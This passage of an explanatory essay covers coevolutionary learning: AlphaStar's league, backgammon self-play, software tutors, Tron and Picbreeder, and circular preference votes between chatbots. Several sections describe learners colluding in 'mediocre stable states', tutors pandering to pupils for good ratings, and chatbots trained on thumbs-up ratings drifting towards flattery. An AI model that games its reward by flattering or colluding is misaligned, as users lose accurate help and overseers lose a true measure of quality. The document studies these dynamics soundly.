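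To measure the whole shape, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several small board games, including Connect Four and Go on three-by-three and four-by-four boards. The programs searched different numbers of moves ahead, and some were designed to lose. They found the Nash equilibrium of each sample, took the strategies in it as the top layer, removed them and repeated the process on the rest. The number of strategies in a layer gives the width at that height. The layers were widest in the middle, as predicted.

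Further experiments tested how large a population has to be to reach stronger strategies. Each started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled between strategies. Larger ones improved more before getting stuck, and above a critical size they reached the best strategy in almost all the experiments. A theorem helps explain this by showing that if a population contains a complete layer, any newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher layer. Populations that start with strong strategies also need less variety, because there are fewer styles to cover near the top. Human data may have given AlphaStar this advantage.

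Not every game has this shape. In Blotto, the layers keep getting wider as play improves, and in a purely cyclic game no population size prevents cycling. The evidence for StarCraft II is also weaker than for the board games because it comes from AlphaStar's own league, where the earliest agents are at the narrow bottom partly because all later ones trained to beat them. The critical population size is also impractical to use, since finding it requires searching the entire game.

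Competition between chatbot answers looks more like Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several battlefields, than like Go. An answer has to balance accuracy, warmth, detail and brevity within a limited length, and nobody designed the contest to reward skill the way board games do. If the resemblance holds, cycling could persist even among very good models.

### Later work and language models

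More recent methods try to stabilise training with a simpler setup than a league. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* scores each learner partly against its current opponents and partly against a reference opponent that changes only occasionally. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this brought strategies about 170 times closer to equilibrium than the same evolutionary method without the reference, though two other methods came closer. It did best in a version with 100 strategies, but PSRO did about ten times better with 1,000. In two games where players gain by cooperating, evolution produced cooperation just as reliably without the reference.

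In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The model itself did not learn. Programs that each evolved against a single human-written opponent beat or tied only 28 per cent of human-written programs on average. The researchers then evolved each new program against earlier champions. There were 77 per cent fewer three-way circles when programs faced up to ten earlier champions than when they faced only the latest. The evolved programs got better against unfamiliar human-written ones even when they faced only the latest champion, so a lineage can contain many circles and still improve.

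Language models can also learn from self-play. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained them on two-player games and reports that their reasoning improved outside those games too. Self-play kept producing gains, while training against a fixed opponent failed. As *Stratagem* (2026) describes the method, a single model plays both sides and receives −1, 0 or 1 at the end. Since one side may have an advantage, the method compares each result with the average for that game and role. If the first player averages 0.2 and the second −0.2, a win counts as 0.8 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Otherwise, training could reward the advantage of going first as if it were good play. Because both players are the current model, the method has no archive of earlier versions to protect against forgetting.

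### Fixed rules and frozen opponents

AlphaStar's league had two advantages that preference training usually lacks. The win condition was fixed, so a player who lost all their buildings was defeated throughout the 44 days of training. The league could also match agents against exact copies of any past opponent, so a main agent that began losing to an old player had lost a skill.

Chatbot developers can rerun an old model, but they can't restore the preferences its raters had at the time. If a new chatbot loses to its predecessor, it may have become worse, or the raters' preferences may have changed. The StarCraft II league didn't have this ambiguity because the game's rules determine who wins.

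## Collusion in backgammon programs and tutoring software

StarCraft's rules define a win, but fixed rules don't guarantee that two learning programs will push each other to play well. Early programs that learned games by self-play usually developed eccentric strategies that fared badly against experts. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) explain this by looking at what each learner gains from the other. In the same year, they and a colleague applied the idea to people learning from software.

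### The meta-game of learning

Pollack and Blair describe learning as an interaction between a teacher, who looks for the student's weaknesses and corrects them, and a student, who tries to placate the teacher and avoid further correction. The teacher asks questions, the student answers, and each receives a payoff. They call this the meta-game of learning, to distinguish it from the game the student is learning. The environment the student is preparing for is outside the meta-game and provides an objective score.

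The teacher's reward is hard to design. If it depends on the student's success, the teacher does best by asking easy questions, and if it depends on the student's failure, by asking impossible ones. The student learns little in either case. Self-play seems to solve this problem because two learners of similar ability set each other questions of about the right difficulty, but their rewards may also lead them to collude.

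Selection can make a program resist correction without any intent to do so. In Pollack and Blair's experiment, the current champion plays a slightly altered challenger and changes only if it loses. Any trait that makes the champion hard to beat therefore tends to last. These traits include skill, but also a habit of playing for draws or sticking to one style of game, which gives challengers fewer chances to find a weakness.

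Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how a habit of choosing one opening grows. Suppose a program plays slightly better after a certain opening. Versions that choose this opening win more often, so they spread. As more games start that way, selection favours skill in the positions that follow over skill in other positions, which makes the opening even more advantageous.

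An opponent that learns can break this loop by becoming good at the same positions, so that the opening no longer gives an advantage. But if the opponent also starts choosing the opening, each player's choices reward the other for specialising, so coevolution can also create a new opportunity for collusion.

### How trading easy wins becomes an equilibrium

Players can also collude by taking turns to lose on purpose, like the chess players Cartlidge imagines. This arrangement looks fragile, because either player could break it and win every game. Whether it lasts depends on the payoffs. The table below uses those of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. Blair (2018), in *Coevolution*, a university lecture, gives the same numbers. Here they represent payoffs in the meta-game from a pair of games, with the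 first player's payoff first:

| | Second player throws one game | Second player always plays to win |
|---|---|---|
| **First player throws one game** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player always plays to win** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each player throws one game, each wins once and neither has its weaknesses exposed. If both always play to win, each still wins once on average but also faces correction, so the payoff is lower.

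Players who meet only once do better by playing to win, whatever the other does. If they keep meeting, betrayal can cost more than it gains. Suppose that a betrayed player never throws a game again. The betrayer then gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. The totals are equal after two rounds, and after three the betrayer has 7 points instead of 9. If δ is the chance of another round, trading wins is an equilibrium when:

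$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

Although backgammon is a zero-sum game, the meta-game of learning it is not, because both players can avoid correction at the same time. Learners can therefore come to share an interest in playing a competitive game badly.

Pollack and Blair call these equilibria mediocre stable states. Two players can reach one without breaking a rule or deceiving anyone. Only a comparison with stronger outside players would reveal how badly both are playing.

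Such a state may also break down. While everyone cooperates, players who retaliate do no better than players who always cooperate, so the unconditional cooperators can spread. Players who always betray can then exploit them. Pollack and Blair suggest that this sort of instability might sometimes help learning by preventing a small group of mediocre champions from staying on top.

### A simple backgammon player

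In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network to play backgammon by playing against itself. A later version, TD-Gammon, reached the level of the world's best players. Many researchers attributed its success to temporal-difference learning, a training method that adjusts the network's estimate of who will win as the game unfolds. Pollack and Blair suspected that much of the success was due to backgammon itself, so they tried a far cruder method.

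Pollack and Blair's network had 3,980 adjustable numbers, or weights, all starting at zero. In each generation, the program made a challenger by changing the champion's weights slightly at random. The challenger replaced the champion if it won more than half of a short series of games. The networks improved quickly, then declined to mediocre play. Pollack and Blair attributed the decline to luck rather than collusion, because a weak challenger with good dice could replace a better champion.

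They made three changes. The two networks played each pair of games with the same dice rolls, swapping who went first. When a challenger succeeded, the champion's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's instead of being replaced by them. The test also became stricter. A challenger at first had to win three games out of four, then five out of six after 10,000 generations, and seven out of eight after 70,000. If each game were a coin toss, an equally good challenger would pass these tests about 31, 11 and 4 per cent of the time.

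After 100,000 generations, the network won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a fairly strong program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times, only one of the new players was competitive. In the other nine runs, the test for challengers had become stricter too early. When they made it stricter only if more than 15 per cent of challengers were succeeding, all ten runs produced competitive players.

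They also trained networks against fixed opponents. Networks facing a weak opponent learned fast at first but slowed once they won most of their games. Networks facing a strong one learned slowly until they began winning more often. A network that played its own current champion outperformed all of them because its chance of winning stayed near 50 per cent.

### Why backgammon may resist collusion

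According to Pollack and Blair, backgammon makes collusion difficult. Players can't settle for draws because the game has none. The dice keep taking the game into new positions, and almost any position can eventually lead to any other, so a player who wanted to stay in familiar positions would have to keep steering the game back to them.

Giving away an easy win is hard too, because a few lucky rolls can turn a bad position into a good one. To measure this, Pollack and Blair had their best network play itself and replayed positions from those games with 200 different sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, each player's chance of winning usually stayed between 15 and 85 per cent, so the network could learn something from almost every position.

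Dice alone are not enough. Monopoly also uses dice, but a player who buys good properties early tends to get further ahead, so the later moves matter less. Blair and Pollack add that backgammon offers many ways to improve, such as blocking the opponent or racing home. They see the same advantage in Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which evolved to compete for a cube. Creatures could improve by growing a slightly longer arm or moving slightly faster. A creature that was good only on the left side of the arena could also gradually extend its skill to the right, since no barrier divided the two sides.

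Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, objected that Pollack and Blair's crude method had not matched his results. His 1992 network with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56 per cent of its games against Pubeval, while their players won 40 to 45 per cent. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best score was 41 per cent. The network's weights had stayed so small that it was in effect adding up separate features of a position and ignoring how they combined. He concluded that the experiment did not justify strong claims about why TD-Gammon worked.

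The dispute shows that collusion is hard to diagnose. Learners can stop improving because of lucky replacements, because their training method is too weak, or because they have reached a mediocre stable state, and their results against each other may look the same in all three cases. Pollack and Blair didn't run their method on a version of backgammon without dice, which would have tested their explanation more directly. Self-play also succeeded in chess and Go, which have no dice, so dice may help but aren't necessary for self-play to work.

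### Pupils and software tutors

Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998) extend the meta-game to people in *Co-evolutionary Learning*. They imagine software tutors that learn how to teach from their pupils' reactions, while the pupils learn from the tutors. Designers would no longer have to work out in advance how each pupil thinks, a step that had made earlier tutoring systems expensive to build. Pupil and tutor could also reward each other, the pupil by choosing a tutor, giving it attention and rating it, and the tutor by deciding what to ask and how to respond.

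Sklar and colleagues expect two forms of collusion between tutor and pupil, each with a parallel in game-playing programs. The first is narrowing the scope, where the tutor and pupil would stay with the pupil's favourite material, just as programs play the same kinds of games over and over. In the second, which the researchers call a silent pact, the tutor would avoid difficult topics and entertain the pupil in return for a good rating, just as programs trade easy wins or play for draws.

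A better choice of reward doesn't easily solve the problem. Sklar and colleagues discuss four things that a good tutor should do and explain how rewarding each of them can go wrong:

| What a tutor should do | What the tutor may do if its reward depends on this | What may happen to the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the material | Stop adapting to the individual pupil | Sees a lot but absorbs little |
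| Give positive feedback | Ask only what the pupil can already answer | Gets bored and learns nothing new |
| Set challenges | Ask questions far beyond the pupil's ability | Becomes confused and discouraged |
| Hold the pupil's interest | Pander to the pupil's whims | Enjoys the lessons without learning much |

Sklar and colleagues warn that a tutor whose reward depends only on attention, selection and ratings may become a "mere entertainer". It may also become obsolete, leaving the pupil to learn alone. A pupil who gains by getting along with the tutor may also neglect their own interests. Sklar and colleagues recommend balancing all four aims and adjusting the balance as the pupil learns. They also wonder whether tutors could offer variety like backgammon's by letting pupils approach a subject from several directions.

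The paper presents an argument and a prototype, InOutMachine, rather than an experiment. InOutMachine gave pupils simple arithmetic problems with a missing number. For example, if the rule was to add 3 and the output was 10, the pupil had to find the input. The program was a way to explore the idea, and the paper's predictions about collusion rest on the analogy with games.

The analogy is imperfect, but the difference makes collusion more likely for tutors. Two players who trade easy wins are always tempted to break the arrangement, so it survives only if they expect to meet again. A pupil who prefers easy lessons and a tutor rewarded according to the pupil's rating have no such temptation. The tutor would lose approval by making the lesson harder, and the pupil would risk harder lessons by giving a lower rating, so the arrangement is stable without any threat of retaliation.

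### What collusion requires

The backgammon and tutoring arguments together suggest four conditions for collusion:

| Condition | Backgammon programs | Pupil and software tutor | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side affects the other's reward | Yes, through game results | Yes, through ratings and choice of lessons | Rewarding the tutor for something other than ratings |
| Both sides gain from an easy option | Yes, because both avoid correction | Yes, if the pupil prefers comfort to progress | Pupils who want to learn |
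| They can keep to the easy option | Rarely, because of the dice | Yes, by choosing familiar topics | A fixed syllabus |
| No outside score affects their rewards | Yes | Yes, if there are no examinations | An examination that affects the tutor's reward |

Suppose a tutor can give either of two lessons. The pupil would score the easy one 8 out of 10 for enjoyment, but it deserves only 2 for what it teaches. The hard one scores 6 for enjoyment and 7 for learning. If learning makes up a share *w* of the tutor's reward and enjoyment makes up the rest, the rewards are:

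$$\text{easy lesson} = 8 - 6w, \qquad \text{hard lesson} = 6 + w$$

The hard lesson scores higher once *w*, the weight on learning, is above 2/7 (about 29 per cent), whether that weight comes from an examination or from pupils who care about learning when they rate the tutor.

But pupils have to judge how much they have learned, and an easy lesson can feel more instructive than it was. If a pupil gives the easy lesson 6 for learning when it deserves 2, learning has to make up more than two-thirds of the overall rating before the hard lesson scores higher. So wanting to learn may not be enough to prevent collusion. An examination avoids this error, but it can cause overspecialisation if the tutor teaches only what the examination covers. It also has no effect on a tutor whose reward doesn't depend on the results.

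Designers can also change the payoffs directly. In *The Teacher's Dilemma*, a dissertation that Pollack supervised, Bader-Natal (2008) developed games in which pupils set problems for each other and do best by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. In theory, three of the games lead perfectly rational players to choose such problems, and in simulations less rational players also moved towards doing so over time. Data from thousands of students who used the games online supported the approach in practice. These results are better evidence that incentives can encourage useful challenges than that tutors and pupils collude without such incentives.

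Learning can also continue when the two sides share an interest. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites 1998 work by Ficici and Pollack on arms races that end because one side collapses or because both reach a stable equilibrium and stop innovating. It also cites a 2019 study in which Moran and Pollack found that a mixture of cooperation and competition produced greater growth in complexity. If that holds for people, users could share many interests with a chatbot and still improve it, as long as they sometimes demanded more than it could easily give.

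People already use language models as tutors, but *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) points out that developers mostly train them to provide answers. A good human tutor also guides pupils towards finding answers themselves. A pupil who wants to finish an exercise quickly may prefer a ready answer, and training on that pupil's ratings would strengthen the model's tendency to give one.

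The same conditions can arise outside education. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings and feeds that rank posts by engagement both use the kind of reward that Sklar and colleagues warned about. In mathematics and programming, problems with checkable answers can serve as an outside examination. Much of the personal advice people seek from chatbots has no such examination, so avoiding collusion there depends more on whether users recognise and reward useful but unwelcome answers. Competition between chatbots would help only if users switched to a more demanding one, and some might switch to an even easier one instead.

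## Tron and Picbreeder, programs selected by people on the internet

Sklar, Blair and Pollack could only predict how software and people would adapt to each other, but Sklar and Pollack were already testing this with Pablo Funes and Hugues Juillé. In September 1997 they put the computer game Tron online and used the results of games against visitors to select which programs survived. About ten years later, the website Picbreeder let visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Both systems kept producing new and better results for a long time, though for different reasons.

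### How visitors selected Tron programs

In Tron, a game from a 1982 film, two motorcycles drive around an arena and leave walls behind them. The first to hit a wall loses. *Animal-Animat Coevolution* (Funes, Sklar and colleagues, 1998) describes a version in which a person on the internet steers one motorcycle and a program steers the other. Each program was a short formula that took the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions and output whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. It had no information about its opponent's position.

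The team had first tried self-play alone, which often ended in collusion, with both programs driving in tight spirals as far from each other as possible. An earlier report on the project, *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology* (1997), describes one program that kept spiralling for as long as its opponent did and attacked if the opponent stopped.

The online system therefore used self-play only to breed candidates. A server started with 1,000 random programs, tested them against 25 opponents, and repeatedly replaced the worse half with offspring of the better half. Fifteen of the opponents were the programs that had done best against people. Meanwhile, visitors played against 100 programs, one chosen at random for each game. Once every new program had played at least ten games and every older one at least five, the server replaced the worst ten of the 100 with new candidates from self-play. Self-play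 produced about 25,000 games an hour, while visitors played a few hundred a day.

A program that happened to meet beginners would win more often, so the team did not simply count wins. For each person *h* who had played the program, they compared how often *h* lost to it with how often *h* lost in general:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h}\left(\frac{\text{losses to this program}}{\text{games against this program}} - \frac{\text{all losses}}{\text{all games}}\right)\left(1-e^{-n_h/10}\right)$$

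Here *n*ₕ is the number of games the person has played in total. If someone has lost 40 per cent of 50 games, including their only game against this program, the program gains 0.60 points. If the person has lost 40 per cent of only five games, it gains 0.24.

This arrangement made it difficult for programs and visitors to collude. A visitor who enjoyed an easy win still lowered the program's score by winning, whereas a pupil who enjoys easy lessons can give the tutor a high rating. Visitors' tastes affected only whether they kept playing.

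### Measuring progress against people who were learning

Over the first 82 days and 37,295 games, the programs' win rate rose from about 28 to 55 per cent. The win rate understates their progress, because the visitors were improving too. A visitor had a 73 per cent chance of losing their first game and a 53 per cent chance of losing their tenth.

Funes and colleagues could not have past visitors play the newer programs, so they counted only the first ten games of each person who had played at least ten, assuming that newcomers were equally good on average whenever they arrived. The programs' win rate against these newcomers rose from about 40 to 74 per cent. The assumption may not hold exactly, since early visitors could have been keener players than later ones.

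In his dissertation, *Evolution of Complexity in Real-World Domains*, Funes (2001) used a better method, estimating the strength of every program and every person with a statistical paired-comparison model in the same family as the Bradley–Terry formula. The system, treated as a single player, started out worse than 70 per cent of the people and ended among the best 5 per cent.

Individual players improved, but the human population as a whole did not, because beginners kept arriving. Funes found that the 78 people who had played at least 400 games rose on average from −2.4 to −0.8 on his scale of strength. The system needed about 100,000 games to improve as much. People who were getting better may have been more likely to stay, so these 78 probably don't represent all visitors. Some of the 12 most frequent players eventually stopped improving or got worse.

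The players' mix of experience helped selection. An expert would have beaten all the early programs, so the beginners kept the two sides from disengaging.

### A scoring rule that stopped progress

Between about game 148,000 and game 220,000, the system stopped improving even though visitors continued to play. Funes traced the problem to the scoring formula, which adds up a program's points from every person it has ever played. An old program that has done 5 percentage points better than average against each of 300 experienced players has about 15 points. A new program that wins its first ten games, against ten people who usually lose 40 per cent of the time, has at most 6. Slightly above-average old programs therefore kept their places while better new ones were removed.

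At about game 234,000, Funes changed the rule so that the server ranked every program, past and present, by estimated strength and kept the top 90. The record of old programs now also served as an archive, since a retired program could return if its new estimate was high enough. Progress resumed, and the system eventually reached the level of a human player in the top 3 per cent. Some of the later gains came from better breeding rather than selection by people, but the system was again stronger than the average new program, which shows that selection was working.

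The same games therefore produced either progress or stagnation, depending on how the server combined their results. Developers who train chatbots on votes make a similar choice when they combine the votes.

### What people added to self-play

To find out whether visitors were necessary, Funes bred programs for 600 generations using self-play alone. He then took the best program from each of ten generations and let people play against them. He also tested these programs against a fixed set of other programs. Four of the ten show how little the two tests agreed:

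| Generation | Games won against the fixed set of programs | Share of other programs it outperformed against people |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 387 | 46.7% | 80.6% |
| 416 | 75.6% | 40.7% |
| 535 | 96.7% | 77.2% |

One program did terribly against both programs and people. Among the other nine, performance against programs had practically no relation to performance against people. Funes concluded that the self-play population was wandering through strategies that only partly overlapped with the ones people use. The test covered only ten programs, but it suggests that self-play can produce good candidates without being able to identify them.

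Variety among the programs also mattered. Funes and colleagues expected that visitors who always faced the same program would quickly have learned to beat it and become bored. One program won 87 per cent of its games partly because the other 99 programs kept visitors from getting used to it.

### Breeding pictures without a shared goal

Visitors to Picbreeder judged pictures entirely by taste, whereas a game of Tron had a winner. As *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes, a visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more of them. The program then produced 15 new images by combining and slightly changing the ones chosen. When visitors were satisfied, they published the result, and anyone else could continue from it, which the site called branching.

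A small network of mathematical functions generated each image. It calculated the brightness of each point from the point's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. A symmetric function such as a bell curve could make the left half mirror the right, while a wave could produce stripes. Networks began with a few functions and gained more as they evolved.

People who breed images alone usually give up after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything interesting appears. Because users could branch from each other's images, no one had to continue for long. One user needed 40 generations to produce a landscape from scratch, while another made a new landscape from it in 14. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations.

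An earlier project, Living Image, put a single population of images online for people to vote on and waited for 300 votes before producing each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had reached generation 25. Secretan and colleagues write that the voters had no way to coordinate conflicting choices, so the images had trouble developing into anything recognisable. Averaging many people's preferences can produce an image that none of them particularly likes.

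Disagreement among users did no harm on Picbreeder because every published image stayed available. If one person wanted to turn a crescent into a face and another into a boat, each could start a separate branch. Users could also change their own goals, as when someone who set out to make an insect saw a promising mountain and pursued that instead. Both differing and changing tastes preserved images that a single fixed standard would have discarded, though the evidence is stronger for the value of differing tastes.

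The best-known example is the Skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors included images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The people who chose them weren't trying to make a skull, and nothing in those images suggested that one would follow.

### Why aiming at the Skull fails

If Picbreeder found the Skull without trying, a search that aims at it might be expected to find it faster. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this with six Picbreeder images. They used the same software but replaced the human visitors with an automatic score for how closely each image matched the target, point by point. The automatic search had 150 images per generation instead of 15 and could run for 30,000 generations. They ran it 20 times for each target:

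| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder visitors saw about 1,100 images, at 15 per generation, before reaching the Skull, while each automatic run tried 4.5 million images without producing it.

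Woolley and Stanley explain that the images that lead to a target often don't look like it. The first seven or so ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them. A more accurate measure of resemblance would reject them even more strongly. When the search did succeed, it built the image piece by piece. Its networks for the Crescent averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections, compared with seven of each in the original.

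The scoring method could guide a search when the network structure was already right, which counts against the objection that the method was simply poor. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct structure for the Simple image and let it adjust only the strengths of the five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, usually within a few hundred generations.

A more serious objection is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after Picbreeder had found them. Picbreeder might have produced thousands of other images instead, and a second Picbreeder would almost certainly not produce the same Skull. They accept this, and note that even a person who tries to breed the Skull again from scratch is virtually certain to fail. Their experiment therefore shows that resemblance to a goal can be a bad guide to reaching it, and that a search without a goal can still find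 things people value. It doesn't show that undirected choice is a better way to reach a particular goal.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained networks to draw Picbreeder images, including the Skull, with gradient descent, the standard way of training AI models. This method reproduced the images, so Woolley and Stanley's failures don't apply to every kind of search. But changing a single connection in Picbreeder's Skull network could open the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. This supports Woolley and Stanley's claim that how a network is produced affects how well it is organised, though it remains a hypothesis that large language models have the same weakness.

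### Fruitful change and drift

Picbreeder's images kept changing, but populations that cycle or drift also keep changing. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to distinguish open-ended change from cycling and drift. It calls a system open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable to an observer. Suppose the observer watches the first *t* outputs and predicts a later output, *T*. The outputs are novel if, for any fixed *t*, there are always outputs further ahead that are harder to predict. They are learnable if, for any fixed *T*, watching more outputs improves the prediction.

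| Sequence of outputs | Does prediction keep getting harder further ahead? | Does watching longer keep helping? |
|---|---|---|
| The same output every time | No | No |
| A repeating cycle | No | Only until the observer knows the cycle |
| Random noise | No | No |
| An open-ended sequence | Yes | Yes |

The Skull's ancestry seems to fit the last row. A viewer couldn't have predicted a skull from the crescent alone, but by following the branch could see how each image built on the one before.

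The definition is less effective at excluding some kinds of drift. A taste that moves one step left or right at random each day counts as novel, because an observer's typical error grows from about 10 steps when predicting 100 days ahead to 20 steps when predicting 400 days ahead. It also counts as learnable, because an observer who watches longer has fewer days left to guess before any given date. This aimless wandering qualifies as open-ended if the taste has unlimited room to move, but not if its range is limited, because the error then stops growing. The definition also doesn't require the outputs to be good for anyone, so a chatbot that kept inventing new and more elaborate kinds of flattery could be open-ended too.

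### Doing the same without people

Researchers have built systems that aim for this kind of variety without human judges. In 2017, Brant and Stanley introduced minimal criterion coevolution, in which simulated robots evolve together with mazes. A robot can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one robot solves it. Neither is ranked beyond that. A maze gains nothing by being too hard for every robot, which removes the selection pressure that drives Hillis's lists and Cartlidge's parasites to get too far ahead. A single run produced a variety of increasingly complex mazes, along with robots that could solve them.

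POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), adds training. It creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers by altering existing courses, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, which trains to cross it. POET also regularly tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers that trained on them from the start. As with the Skull, skills learned elsewhere were necessary.

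These systems replace taste with a test of whether something is solvable, and no such test exists for pictures.

### Many branches and one shared model

Like Living Image, chatbot developers usually pool many people's choices, which they use to train one shared model. If some users want blunt answers and others want gentle ones, the model can't split into a version for each group. Each new version replaces the last for all users, so a style that only a few people valued may disappear. Picbreeder avoided this problem by letting users with incompatible preferences develop separate branches.

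The stakes were also much lower. A bad picture wastes a few seconds of a visitor's time, and a person can see at once whether they like it. A chatbot's answer about a medical symptom may please its reader and still be wrong. Picbreeder had no such gap between appeal and quality, because its pictures only had to appeal to visitors.

Both websites also depended on volunteers. Picbreeder received almost 90,000 visits by 2011, but most visitors showed little interest in breeding images. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley gives a later count of just over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images. In Tron, half of all games involved people who had already played at least 87 games. The people who shaped these programs chose to return for fun, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot at work can't leave as easily.

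Personalised chatbots would be closer to Picbreeder, since each could follow one user's tastes. But Picbreeder's users also built on images that strangers had made, and a chatbot that learned from only one user would not let that user build on other people's work in this way.

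## Whether human votes between chatbots run in circles

Even if each person ranks chatbot answers consistently, their pooled votes may be circular, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that keeps changing to win such votes could cycle like the players in the numbers game. How likely this is depends on how often real votes are circular and on how developers train on them.

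### A circular majority of consistent people

Suppose three raters compare a brief answer, a warm answer and a detailed answer:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Warm | Detailed |
| 2 | Warm | Detailed | Brief |
| 3 | Detailed | Brief | Warm |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer the brief answer to the warm one, raters 1 and 2 prefer the warm answer to the detailed one, and raters 2 and 3 prefer the detailed answer to the brief one. Each answer wins one contest by two votes to one and loses another by the same margin, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox.

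No set of scores can represent a circle, so the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when all three answers have the same score. It then predicts an even split, although the winner of each contest gets 67 per cent of the votes. Training on these scores would not favour any answer, as in disengagement, even though every rater has a firm opinion.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, scores can rank answers in the majority's order unless the majority's preferences form a circle. They also show that every longer circle contains a circle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circle. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form one. Researchers can therefore find out whether any circles exist by checking only groups of three.

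### How likely circles are in theory

If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations are circular, or 5.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues find about 6 per cent when they divide a population among the six rankings in random proportions.

More answers make a circle much more likely because the number of trios grows quickly, from 120 among 10 answers to 1,140 among 20. Three raters who ranked the answers at random would produce about 7 circular trios on average among 10 answers and about 63 among 20. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of having no circle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

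Their proof also covers raters who partly agree. In this version each answer has a weight, λ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers, and so on. The chance that a rater prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so an unlimited population of such raters would have no circles. The circles in the theorem arise by chance when a limited number of raters is drawn. For any given set of answers with different weights, adding enough raters would remove them.

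In the brief, warm and detailed example, a larger sample would show the same circle if each rater stands for a third of the population. So the theorem shows that small panels of raters will often produce circular data, but whether the underlying preferences are circular depends on whether people fall into camps like these.

### What the votes contain

Most of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) analysed an early release of 33,000 conversations with 20 models. GPT-4 beat all 19 others. Three of the weaker models formed a circle, in which RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy by 2, and GPT4All beat RWKV by 2. Changing one vote in either of the close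 contests would have produced a tie and broken the circle.

A newer analysis looks at seven sets of human votes, including the same early conversations. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, wanted to know whether one model usually beats all the others, since their method for finding the best model relies on this:

| Votes on | Model that beat all others | Circle among the rest? |
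|---|---|---|
| Early Chatbot Arena conversations | GPT-4 | Yes, the same three weak models |
| Text answers, Chatbot Arena | Llama 4 Maverick | No |
| Web search, Chatbot Arena | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | No |
| Understanding images, Chatbot Arena | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Yes |
| Generating images, Chatbot Arena | An anonymised model, "A" | Yes |
| Generating images, TigerLab | PlayGround V2.5 | No |
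| Generating videos, TigerLab | StableVideoDiffusion | Yes |

All seven sets had an overall winner, and four also contained a circle. The circles may be partly noise. In the Chatbot Arena votes on generated images, B beat D with 52 per cent, D beat C with 52 per cent and C beat B with 51 per cent. It takes about 2,500 votes on a single pair to distinguish 52 per cent from an even split with reasonable confidence, and about 10,000 to distinguish 51 per cent. If three models were exactly equal, chance alone would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of results are circles.

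An overall winner also limits cycling, because a model that already behaves like the winner would not get more votes by switching to any available alternative. But the winner is only the best of the models compared, and developers keep releasing new ones.

Votes from people using ordinary apps look even less circular. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, collected 501,003 comparisons by occasionally showing users answers from two or three anonymous models during a conversation. They analysed the votes with the method of Bertrand and colleagues, which gives each model two numbers, *u* and *v*:

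$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)}}$$

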